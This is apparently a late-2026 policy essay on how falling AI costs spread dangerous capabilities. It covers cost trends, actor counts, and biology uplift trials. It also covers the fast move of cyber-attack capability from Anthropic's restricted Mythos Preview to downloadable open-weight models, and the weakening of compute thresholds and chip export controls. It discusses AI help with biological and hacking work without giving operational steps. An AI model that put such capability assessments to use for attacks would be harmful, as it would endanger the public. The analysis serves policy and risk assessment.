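Enrichment is a fairly ordinary physical technology, while AI improves fast even by the standards of software. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, sorted about five million US patents into 1,757 technologies. They estimated how fast each technology improves from how central its patents are in the patent citation network. The average technology improves by 19% a year, and 83% of technologies improve by less than 25%. The twenty fastest all involve software. The fastest, computer network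 management, has an estimated rate of 229%. The rate is an exponent in their formula, so 229% means an almost tenfold improvement each year.

Most of these rates are predictions, because few people have measured software's performance over long periods. The team calibrated its method on 30 technologies with long-term performance data. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) lists rates from an earlier study of 28 technologies, including 43% a year for memory chips and 65% for sending data by optical fibre. A prediction of 229% is far higher. The method may also miss fast progress in narrow fields. It predicts only 5.6% a year for a group of patents on making, detecting and copying biological molecules, although the cost of reading a genome was falling much faster. The group covers far more than sequencing, so its average could hide a few fast products. The exact rates deserve little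 trust, but software probably does rank above mechanical and chemical technologies.

Enrichment shows why the cost of physical things can fall only so far. Centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each unit of enrichment, or $4 worth at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The market price of a unit passed $200 in 2025, so free electricity would save about 2%. The rest of the price covers machines, buildings, staff and, during a shortage, extra profit. A weapons programme also has to pay for much more than enrichment.

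Software's minimum cost is much lower, but it isn't zero, because even a copied model needs a computer to run on. Epoch AI suspects that models below a certain size will never be good at carrying out general tasks on their own, however well their developers distil them. If so, the minimum is the cost of the memory and chips needed to run a model of that size, and it can fall only as fast as hardware gets cheaper.

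Some of the gap between AI and nuclear weapons may come from demand. AI companies compete for customers all over the world, while no nuclear weapons industry does. Products, including weapons, tend to get cheaper as factories make more of them. Singh and colleagues cite research on military goods in the Second World War, in which growing production experience accounted for roughly half of the fall in cost. But power companies have been buying uranium enrichment for over half a century, and its price still fell slowly. This suggests that physical costs explain more of the gap than a lack of customers does.

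### Whether AI's rates will last

The record for AI covers about a decade of training and only a few years of prices. The best reason to expect the trend to continue comes from other technologies. Singh and colleagues review several large collections of performance data and conclude that most technologies improve at a roughly constant rate for decades, with random ups and downs. Because of these fluctuations, a short stretch of data can show an apparent slowdown that later disappears.

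The fall in the cost of reading DNA slowed sharply after 2011, and the fall in AI costs may slow too. Part of AI's progress has come from gains that can't be repeated indefinitely. Pilz and colleagues note that chips built to calculate with shorter, less precise numbers raised performance per dollar by up to tenfold, but chip designers can shorten the numbers only a little further.

The rates of decline could also rise for a while if better methods caused the acceleration in pretraining loss that Cotra and Denain measured at OpenAI. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee who thinks gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The companies that make those gains may not share them, in which case the frontier would move faster but latecomers' costs would not fall at the same rate.

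A change in the rate of decline matters more than which of today's estimates is correct. Suppose the cost of a capability falls by 10× a year for three years, then by only 1.5× a year, as fast as chips improve. The first thousand-fold fall takes three years and the second takes 17. A yearly factor of 3× to 10× seems a reasonable basis for planning three to five years ahead, but it is close to useless for 2040.

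### Cryptography as a precedent

Cryptography may be a closer precedent for AI than any weapon. It was once expensive and mostly a matter for governments. A codebreaking machine cost the US Navy about $50,000 in 1943, or nearly $1 million in today's money, and for decades after the war intelligence agencies did most of the serious research in secret. In 1976 and 1977, American academics worked out how two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. British government mathematicians had already found much the same methods but kept them secret.

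Early personal computers were too slow to run these methods comfortably. But computing became 1.5 times cheaper each year, which made it about 11,000 times cheaper in 2000 than in 1977. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program for personal computers, and copies soon reached other countries. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and the government investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case. In January 2000 the government removed most of its limits on exporting commercial encryption.

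Much of this applies to AI. A trained model is a file that costs a lot to create and almost nothing to copy, companies want to sell it, and many researchers want to publish their methods. Cryptography also shows that cheaper chips alone can weaken a control in a little over twenty years. With AI, better methods lower the cost too. If methods improve 3× a year and chips 1.5×, the cost falls 11,000-fold in about six years.

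The precedent applies better to using a copied model than to training a new one. Zimmermann could write PGP on an ordinary computer, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Governments can still try to control those chips, as they tried to limit exports of fast computers during the Cold War.

Governments also had less reason to keep restricting cryptography. Banks and online shops needed it, and American software companies complained that the export rules made them lose foreign sales. A government that believed a program could help people make weapons would presumably accept more commercial damage before lifting its restrictions.

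The largest difference is that cryptography mainly helped defenders, and cheaper computing increased their advantage. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try but adds very little work for the user. In 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 broke the American standard cipher, which had 56-bit keys, in under three days. In 2001 the government adopted a replacement with keys of at least 128 bits, so an attacker has at least 2⁷² times as many keys to try. If the cost of computing keeps falling by a factor of 1.5 a year, an attacker with the same budget will have to wait about 120 years to be able to search all the 128-bit keys as quickly.

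Defenders have no such guarantee with AI. Pilz and colleagues suggest that defenders could use the best models to repair software before attackers with weaker models find the flaws, but that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. Installing a longer encryption key costs almost nothing, but protecting a population against a disease takes vaccines, masks and hospitals, which get cheaper at the same rate as other physical goods.

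## How many actors a falling cost lets in

When an AI capability gets ten times cheaper, perhaps ten times as many people and organisations can afford it. Most of them don't want to hurt anyone, and most of those who do also lack other things they would need for an attack. The number of dangerous actors may therefore grow much more slowly than the number of possible buyers. How fast it grows depends largely on whether the AI was the main thing that would-be attackers lacked.

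### Who gets a capability, and when

Pilz and colleagues use a single curve, which accounts for both chips and methods, to show how much performance a given sum of money buys at a given date. The curve shifts as chips and methods improve. A given level of performance then costs less, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). Actors who could already afford a model can also train a better one on the same budget (the performance effect).

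The model includes a large investor who wants to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. Their budgets stay fixed, and at first none of them can afford to train an AI system with some new capability. As the cost falls, the large investor can afford it first, because the largest budget buys the most performance at any date. The company can afford it later, and eventually the individual or small group can too.

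Suppose the large investor has $100 million, the company $5 million and the individual $5,000. The investor has just reached the new capability, and its cost falls 4.5× a year. The company can afford it after two years and the individual after about six and a half. But after those first two years, $100 million buys what would have cost $2 billion at the start, so the investor is well ahead of the company. A faster fall shortens the wait but doesn't change the order in which they reach a capability. At 10× a year, the company can afford the original capability after 16 months.

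But the largest budgets grow. If the investor's spending rises 3.5× a year, as training costs for leading models have, a run costs $4.3 billion after three years. A capability that first appears in that run will take four and a half years, instead of two, to come within the company's $5 million budget. Secret methods widen the lead further, and Pilz and colleagues note that these methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs.

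Open-weight AI models have nevertheless stayed within a year of the frontier. The simple model doesn't account for this because it is based on the assumption that everyone has to train their own AI.

Heim and Pilz call the time before others can reproduce a new capability the "critical period". The leader can use it to warn governments and build defences, but in some cases that won't protect anyone:

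- Extra performance may stop being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one gains its owner almost nothing and everyone else catches up.
- The attacker's job may be much easier than the defender's. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent that somebody develops with a fairly weak model. A much better model might still not find a cure.
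- The leader may not notice what its model can do until many people are using it.
- The leader may not be first. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing of GPT-3, so a dangerous specialised model might be within a small actor's budget from the start.

Somebody also has to build the defences, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that companies will always do so unprompted. Some defences need legal permission, for example to access other people's networks.

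### An illustrative count

Suppose, only for illustration, that 50 actors in the world could spend $100 million on a training run, and that the number able to spend a given sum doubles each time the sum halves.

| Cost of the capability | Actors able to pay |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 50 |
| $10 million | 500 |
| $1 million | 5,000 |
| $100,000 | 50,000 |

Under this rule, the number of possible holders grows as fast as the cost falls. For AI, that means 3 to 10 times as many each year. If the cost fell as slowly as the price of enriching uranium, the number would grow by 3% a year.

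In 2001 the economist Robert Axtell found that the sizes of American firms roughly follow this rule, so firms with at least 1,000 employees are about a tenth as common as firms with at least 100. But AI budgets may follow a different pattern. If the number of actors who can afford a sum is inversely proportional to the sum raised to a power *k*, a tenfold fall in cost multiplies that number by 10^*k*, which is about 3 when *k* is 0.5 and about 32 when *k* is 1.5. For a thousandfold fall, the two results differ by a factor of 1,000, so the table is not a forecast.

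The count also includes every company that could pay for the model but never would, and it doesn't account for skill. At the bottom of the table, not knowing how to train a model probably limits people more than the price does.

### From able to dangerous

To be dangerous, an actor needs the AI, the intent to do harm, the other inputs and enough organisation to combine them. Intent has made a large difference with nuclear weapons. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, cited estimates that 40 or more countries knew how to make them. Nine countries have them now. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil all enrich uranium for power stations, yet none has built a bomb. Organisation mattered too, since by Hymans's count only ten of the seventeen dedicated programmes succeeded.

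This record offers only limited reassurance about AI. Nine out of forty is more than a fifth, and if even one in a thousand of the 50,000 actors in the table meant harm, there would be 50 of them. Governments could also influence other governments by offering alliances or threatening sanctions, but these do little to restrain a small group that nobody has heard of.

The other requirements reduce the number again. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred of those who can pay wants to do harm, one in ten of these has the other inputs, and one in ten of those who have them is well enough organised. The expected number of dangerous actors is then 0.5 if 5,000 can pay, and 5 if 50,000 can. The second figure is probably too high, because the newcomers are poorer, and somebody who can only just afford a $100,000 model can't also pay for a laboratory and its staff.

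The share of would-be attackers who can organise the work can change, as well as their total number. If a model's advice enabled half of them to do it, instead of a tenth, the number of dangerous actors would rise fivefold with no change in price. For biological weapons, where skill has been the main obstacle, how much a model raises this share matters more than what the model costs.

### Can a model supply the missing skill?

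AI models already outscore most specialists on written tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on laboratory problems in their own specialities. These scores don't show whether a beginner can turn that knowledge into working experiments, which researchers have started to test in controlled trials.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the largest of these trials. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research non-profit, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of low-risk biology tasks in a real laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the best models then available from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters. Scientists who didn't know which group a participant belonged to judged the results.

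The AI made no clear difference to the main result. In the trial's paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of participants with AI completed all the core tasks (four people), compared with 6.6% of those without it (five people). With so few successes, a trial of this size could reliably detect only about a threefold improvement, so it rules out a dramatic effect, but AI could still have given a smaller, useful benefit. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and on 16 of 17 smaller steps. Active Site estimates that AI multiplied the average novice's chances of success by between 0.69 and 2.4.

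Most specialists had expected more. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey that asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 forecasters with strong records to predict the outcome. METR reports that the result surprised most of them and led several to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

METR's account, by one of the people who ran the trial, draws five lessons:

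- Trials are slower than AI companies. Four new leading models came out while this one was running, so METR's author suggests running a trial about every six months to check the quicker written tests. That works only for releases that a company can reverse, which excludes open weights.
- Good staff are harder to find than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some written biology tests, but it took four people more than a year.
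- The most worrying cases are harder to study. A trial with teams of experts would need scarcer participants and a way to measure success at something new.
- A trial can mislead in either direction. For example, 40% of participants never showed the AI a picture of their work, and people with more practice might get more out of the same model.
- Companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good ones take months to build.

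Later work suggests that bad advice was part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to check a planning step that needed only a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting it right, but only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on work may have been as high as 41%, instead of the 21% that the original count implied.

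Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025, and give better answers to badly worded questions, so the next trial will probably show a larger effect. Hands-on skill may still matter, though, because more than half of those with a workable plan failed, and the people who planned badly might have done even worse in the lab if given one.

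AI helps beginners far more when the task can be done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices such problems in biology. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on some tests they beat experts. They also tended to do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that many of them added little.

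Government testers have found something similar. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports on AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for some difficult virology work as those with only the internet. In AISI's internal studies, novices with a model could also succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This is compatible with Active Site's result, because a few novices succeeded in both of Active Site's groups too, and the important measure is how many more succeed because of the AI.

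Trained people may gain more than beginners. Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs a planning exercise when it tested Mythos Preview, its leading model of April 2026. Those with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

None of these trials tested experienced people doing laboratory work, though the danger may appear first among them. Together, the trials suggest that by 2026 AI had removed much of the difficulty of finding and understanding biological knowledge. They are much weaker evidence that it had removed the difficulty of doing the laboratory work. For now, a tenfold fall in the price of a model should increase the number of people capable of a biological attack by far less than tenfold.

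### Seven months from restricted to downloadable

Hacking needs much less besides the AI, though an attacker still has to choose a target and get a first foothold. AISI tests models on an attack against a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In July 2026, a single attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, according to AISI. The simulated network is an easy target because it has no defenders responding to the attack.

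Mythos Preview is a good test of how fast such a capability spreads, because Anthropic tried to limit access to the model. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to a consortium of eleven organisations, citing its ability to attack computer systems. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests and found that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend.

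| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights | How it compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Closed, selected users only | About seven months ahead of trend |
| April | GPT-5.5 | Closed | A jump similar to Mythos Preview's |
| July | GPT-5.6 | Closed | Ahead of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench |
| July | Kimi K3 | Open | Well behind leading American models |
| By September | GLM-5.3 | Open | About level with Mythos Preview, according to Lambert |
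| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Level with Mythos 5, released in June |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also appeared in April, less than a month after Mythos Preview, and AISI saw a similar jump in it. By July GPT-5.6 had overtaken Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, although OpenAI kept GPT-5.6's strongest security features for approved users, according to SC Media. OpenAI can hardly have copied Mythos Preview in under a month. It was probably close to the same capability already, so Anthropic's restrictions could only delay access for people without a leading laboratory of their own.

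Open-weight models took longer, and some early reports made them look closer to catching up than they were. The Decoder describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the software analyses that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. But an attacker who finds a flaw still has to build something that exploits it, and Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's major advance was in building exploits. The chief technology officer of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that GLM-5.2 had beaten one of Anthropic's products at detecting one kind of flaw, but that open models hadn't caught up with Mythos on the abilities that mattered most.

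Government tests in July supported this. In the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had an overall score of 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). On the 32-step attack, TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Four closed models that anyone could use had already completed the whole attack in earlier tests.

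The gap then closed quickly. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that GLM-5.3, whose weights were out by September, reached the level of Mythos Preview. If so, it caught up in about five months. Barry measured a lag of six or seven months, which, counted back from September, would put GLM-5.3 slightly behind Mythos Preview.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, gives stronger evidence. It compares Moonshot's newer model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. The two did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security, and neither completed the hardest one. AISI didn't test Mythos Preview, but Mythos 5 is a later model from the same line and is unlikely to be weaker. If it isn't weaker, then by November anyone could download a model at least as good as Mythos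 Preview, which Anthropic had restricted seven months earlier.

Moonshot had tried to prevent this. In October it said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If the cut weakened the model, it didn't do so enough to keep the model below the June frontier.

### Do defenders gain as much?

A cheaper model also helps the people who repair software, and one fix can protect every user. These defenders often have the source code, which an outside attacker may not. The leading companies also give selected defenders their best models first, as happened with Mythos Preview. Defenders who weren't selected can use open-weight models, which also let them test private systems without sending data to an AI company.

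People disagree about whether this is enough. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos's weights in April. By then GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and little seemed to have changed.

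A wave of serious software flaws and reported break-ins followed, which people called "Black October". On 30 October Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive period of repairs. Lambert still expects people to muddle through, and points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

But GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April. Defenders had about five months to use Mythos Preview and its rivals before GLM-5.3's weights came out, whereas an April release would have let attackers start at the same time as defenders. A quiet month is also weak evidence, because victims often take longer than a month to discover a break-in.

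Black October is ambiguous too. Defenders find and publish many flaws themselves, so a surge in disclosures may mean that the repairs are working. But the surge also gives defenders more to repair, and Lambert cites a report that the specialists who respond to attacks are already overstretched. Attackers can also learn from each published flaw where to look on any machine whose owner hasn't yet installed the fix.

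The answer probably differs by kind of software. A browser maker can send a fix to most of its users within days, so a lead of five to seven months is plenty of time. Hospitals and factories often run old equipment for years without updates, and some of its makers no longer exist. A model that finds flaws in that equipment more cheaply helps attackers at once, but it helps defenders only if somebody pays to replace the equipment.

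## What falling costs do to limits on chips and training

People who want to limit AI often compare advanced chips with fissile material. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips. Both are physical things that inspectors can count, and both come from few places. Barnett notes that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers sell the memory and machinery those factories need.

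AI differs from nuclear weapons in that the number of chips needed for a given capability keeps shrinking. Physics sets how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, so the International Atomic Energy Agency still plans its inspections around fixed amounts. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips in about eight weeks. If training methods become 3× more efficient each year, 228 of the same chips could match V3 in the same time after two years, and 25 could after four. Inspectors who could safely ignore a room with 25 chips in 2024 would then have to visit it in 2028.

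Customers can also rent chips from another country, which nobody can do with plutonium. But chips are easier to control in one respect, because they become outdated within a few years. A government that controls the supply of new chips therefore has leverage over frontier AI even if it has lost track of the old ones.

### Three laws with a compute line

Some laws apply once a developer has used more than a set amount of training compute, regardless of how many chips it used. Lawmakers like these compute thresholds because a developer can calculate its training compute before a run starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

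| Law | Line | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the weights |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force since January 2026 | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents; companies with over $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework |
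| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties for large developers, with incident reports due within 72 hours |

None of these laws bans a model for exceeding a compute threshold. The European threshold also creates only a presumption. A company can argue that its model doesn't pose the risks the law covers, and the Commission can apply the rules to a model trained with less compute.

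### The same line misses capabilities and catches more models

Suppose a capability needs 10²⁵ FLOP today, exactly the European line. The line stays where it is while methods improve.

| Years from now | Compute needed if methods improve 3× a year | If they improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 10²² |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 10²⁰ |

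After two years at the slower rate, a developer can reach the same capability with about a ninth of the compute that would trigger the law. Lawmakers would have to cut the compute threshold by two-thirds every year to keep covering that capability.

This has already happened. Repeating GPT-4's training run today would take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which the European duties begin. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a much stronger model, but its pretraining took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold, though post-training also counts and may push the total over. Magic matched the base version of V4 Pro with about a sixtieth of the threshold compute.

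A fixed threshold for training compute also covers more models each year, because budgets grow and chips get cheaper. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed such thresholds. They expected the computing used for AI to grow about 4.1× a year. They assigned 30% to 40% of it to training models for release, then divided that share between large and small training runs in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

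| Line | Models above it in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 (45 to 148) |

These aren't forecasts of how many models the laws will cover. The European rules don't apply to a model that its developer offers only in China, for example, but they may apply to a company that modifies someone else's model. The database behind the forecast leaves out many models that are less notable, so Kumar and Manning think their central figures are more likely too low than too high.

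A regulator with a fixed staff might prefer a threshold that rises with the largest training runs, such as a tenth of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that this would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But it would miss more of the models that have a given capability, because the threshold rises while the compute needed for that capability falls. They estimate that the compute used to train the largest models grows 4× to 5× a year. If methods also improve 3× a year, a capability that needs the world's largest run today would fall below the threshold within a year.

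How much this matters depends on the purpose of the law. If lawmakers mainly want warning of what the newest models can do, a compute threshold near the frontier is appropriate, and it matters little if models with older capabilities fall below it. If they worry about a particular capability, such as help with biological weapons, no fixed threshold will keep identifying the models that have it. California's law partly allows for this by requiring a state agency to recommend updated definitions every year.

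### Fast computers in the 1990s

The United States has tried to control computing power before. Export controls were fairly simple during the Cold War because there were only a few supercomputers in the world and American companies made almost all of them. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, wrote that the woeful state of Soviet-bloc technology, once outsiders could see it, showed the impact of Western controls. Central planning was surely also a cause.

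The controls became harder to maintain in the 1990s. Regulators required a licence for computers above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and they had to keep raising that threshold.

| Date | Speed above which an export needed a licence (MTOPS) | Exports covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Any destination |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Any destination |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia |
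| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

From 1996 to 2002, the US export limit on computer performance for civilian buyers in China and Russia rose 27-fold, or about 1.7× a year. That is slightly faster than chip performance per dollar has tended to improve. In 1992, the US government defined a high-performance computer as anything above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). By 2004, new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

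GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, explains how officials chose the August 2000 limit. Manufacturers expected to sell ordinary eight-processor machines that ran at 26,000 MTOPS by early 2001. Officials thought they couldn't control a product that common, so they set the limit just above it, at 28,000 MTOPS. They gave much less thought to what a foreign army could do with such computers. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 military uses for computers up to the new limit, but the president's report to Congress discussed only 22.

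GAO also found that the controls were "ineffective". People had linked ordinary, uncontrolled machines into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single computer. One such cluster was at a research centre in India. Officials at Los Alamos said, however, that running a cluster was harder than building one, so an army that had to rely on clusters was still at a disadvantage. GAO also concluded that MTOPS was by then a poor measure of a computer's real performance.

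President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard, but a 1998 law required him to keep them. After the next increase, Congress's auditors at the GAO objected again in *Export Controls* (2002) and asked for a more thorough justification. In 2006 the government adopted a new unit of speed.

Two trends now weaken AI controls, but officials in the 1990s faced only one of them, the falling price of hardware. A military calculation presumably needed about as many operations in 2002 as in 1992, apart from improvements in software. For AI, the number of operations needed for a given capability also falls, probably faster than the price of chips. On the other hand, mass-market processors could replace a supercomputer in 2000, whereas a frontier training run today still needs chips from very few factories.

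### Controls on AI chips in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2026 it loosened the rules in one respect and tightened them in another.

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) dropped the presumption that the US government would block exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The bureau, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, now decides case by case. A seller may send China at most half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips first. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who say the head of the bureau pressed staff to approve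 these sales faster.

In November the bureau moved against Chinese companies that use American chips abroad. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States can avoid the new requirement if they report their activities. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), and companies with existing business have 90 days to get a licence.

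The more unusual part of the rule concerns who uses a chip, wherever it is. 박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, explains that a data centre abroad needs a licence for its chips if it provides large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That is about 760 H100s at Nvidia's published speeds. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 was nearly three times as large, so the rule would have covered it. At 3× a year, though, better methods would shrink a run like V3's to that size in about a year.

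The same rule formally repeals the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the government had never enforced. Besides restricting chips, the framework would have imposed the first American export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Without it, American export policy on AI again relies almost entirely on controlling hardware.

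### How much have the controls delayed China?

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but bans on advanced chips were. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model's world knowledge was narrower than that of the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. Companies have little reason to advertise such a weakness, so the admission is decent evidence that the controls had some effect.

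The size of the effect is much harder to estimate. The best Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier by perhaps four to eight months, but nobody knows how far behind they would be if the controls had never existed. Distillation, talent and money also affect the gap.

Simple arithmetic suggests that even a severe shortage of computing causes only a limited delay. If controls leave a developer with a tenth of the computing it wants, it can match a given capability once methods have improved tenfold, which takes about two years at 3× a year and one year at 10×. At the faster rate, a developer with about a third of the computing it wants would lag by six months. A shortage matters more when a developer wants to serve many customers at once, or in a continuing race, where the leader keeps advancing and needs more chips each time.

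A chip shortage may also make developers more efficient. DeepSeek had a strong reason to save compute, and it published many of the methods it found, which made catching up less expensive for everyone else. But American companies also save a lot of money when they find better methods, so it isn't clear that the controls made much difference to how fast costs fell overall.

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a larger figure from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, which says its data show that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. That would be around a million chips, at roughly 1.5 kilowatts for each chip, including cooling and the rest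 of the server. Neither estimate is based on an official count, and they don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different periods and perhaps different routes.

A million chips would be nearly 500 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. A leak of chips that is far too small to give China the lead can therefore still be more than enough for many groups there to match an older model. Export controls may slow a rival reasonably well for some years, but they do little to keep a capability rare once a few hundred chips are enough to reproduce it.

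The new rule on remote access should hurt Chinese companies that train their models in places such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects some of them to move training to China and run finished models abroad. The rule has already imposed costs, since SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after it. Some of that business may come back under licence.

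### A proposed ceiling on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for an international limit. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI much smarter than people, possibly for decades. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects such AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Scher also made the 60× estimate of the yearly fall in training compute.

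| Training run or cluster | Rule under the proposed agreement |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |
| More than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in one place | Only in a monitored facility |

The ceiling is a tenth of the European threshold. Existing models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) are already above it, though people could keep using them. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because they expected methods to improve before any agreement took effect.

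The limit on clusters fits the limits on training fairly well at first. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, they would take about two weeks to do 10²² FLOP and four years to do 10²⁴. But if methods kept improving 3× a year, after a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no permission, would do as well as a run of 10²⁴ does today. At 10× a year, this would take two years.

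The proposal therefore also restricts research. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and they worry that one big discovery could weaken the compute ceiling as much as years of ordinary progress would. They cite an estimate that the switch to transformers alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. New kinds of AI might need so much less compute than today's that the ceiling would become irrelevant.

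Magic, a single company, matched a DeepSeek run that used nearly ten times as much compute as the agreement would allow. Magic's own run used a sixth of the limit, so it would have needed approval but could have gone ahead. At least one of Magic's three earlier large runs would have exceeded the limit, so the agreement might have prevented this advance. It could not prevent an advance that researchers make with small runs, unless the restrictions on research also worked.

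If the ban on frontier training held, though, methods would probably improve more slowly. Some of the measured fall in catch-up cost comes from distilling ever stronger models, which nobody would be making under the agreement. That is a good reason not to apply Scher's 60× while the agreement is in force. Developers could still learn from existing models, so improvement wouldn't stop.

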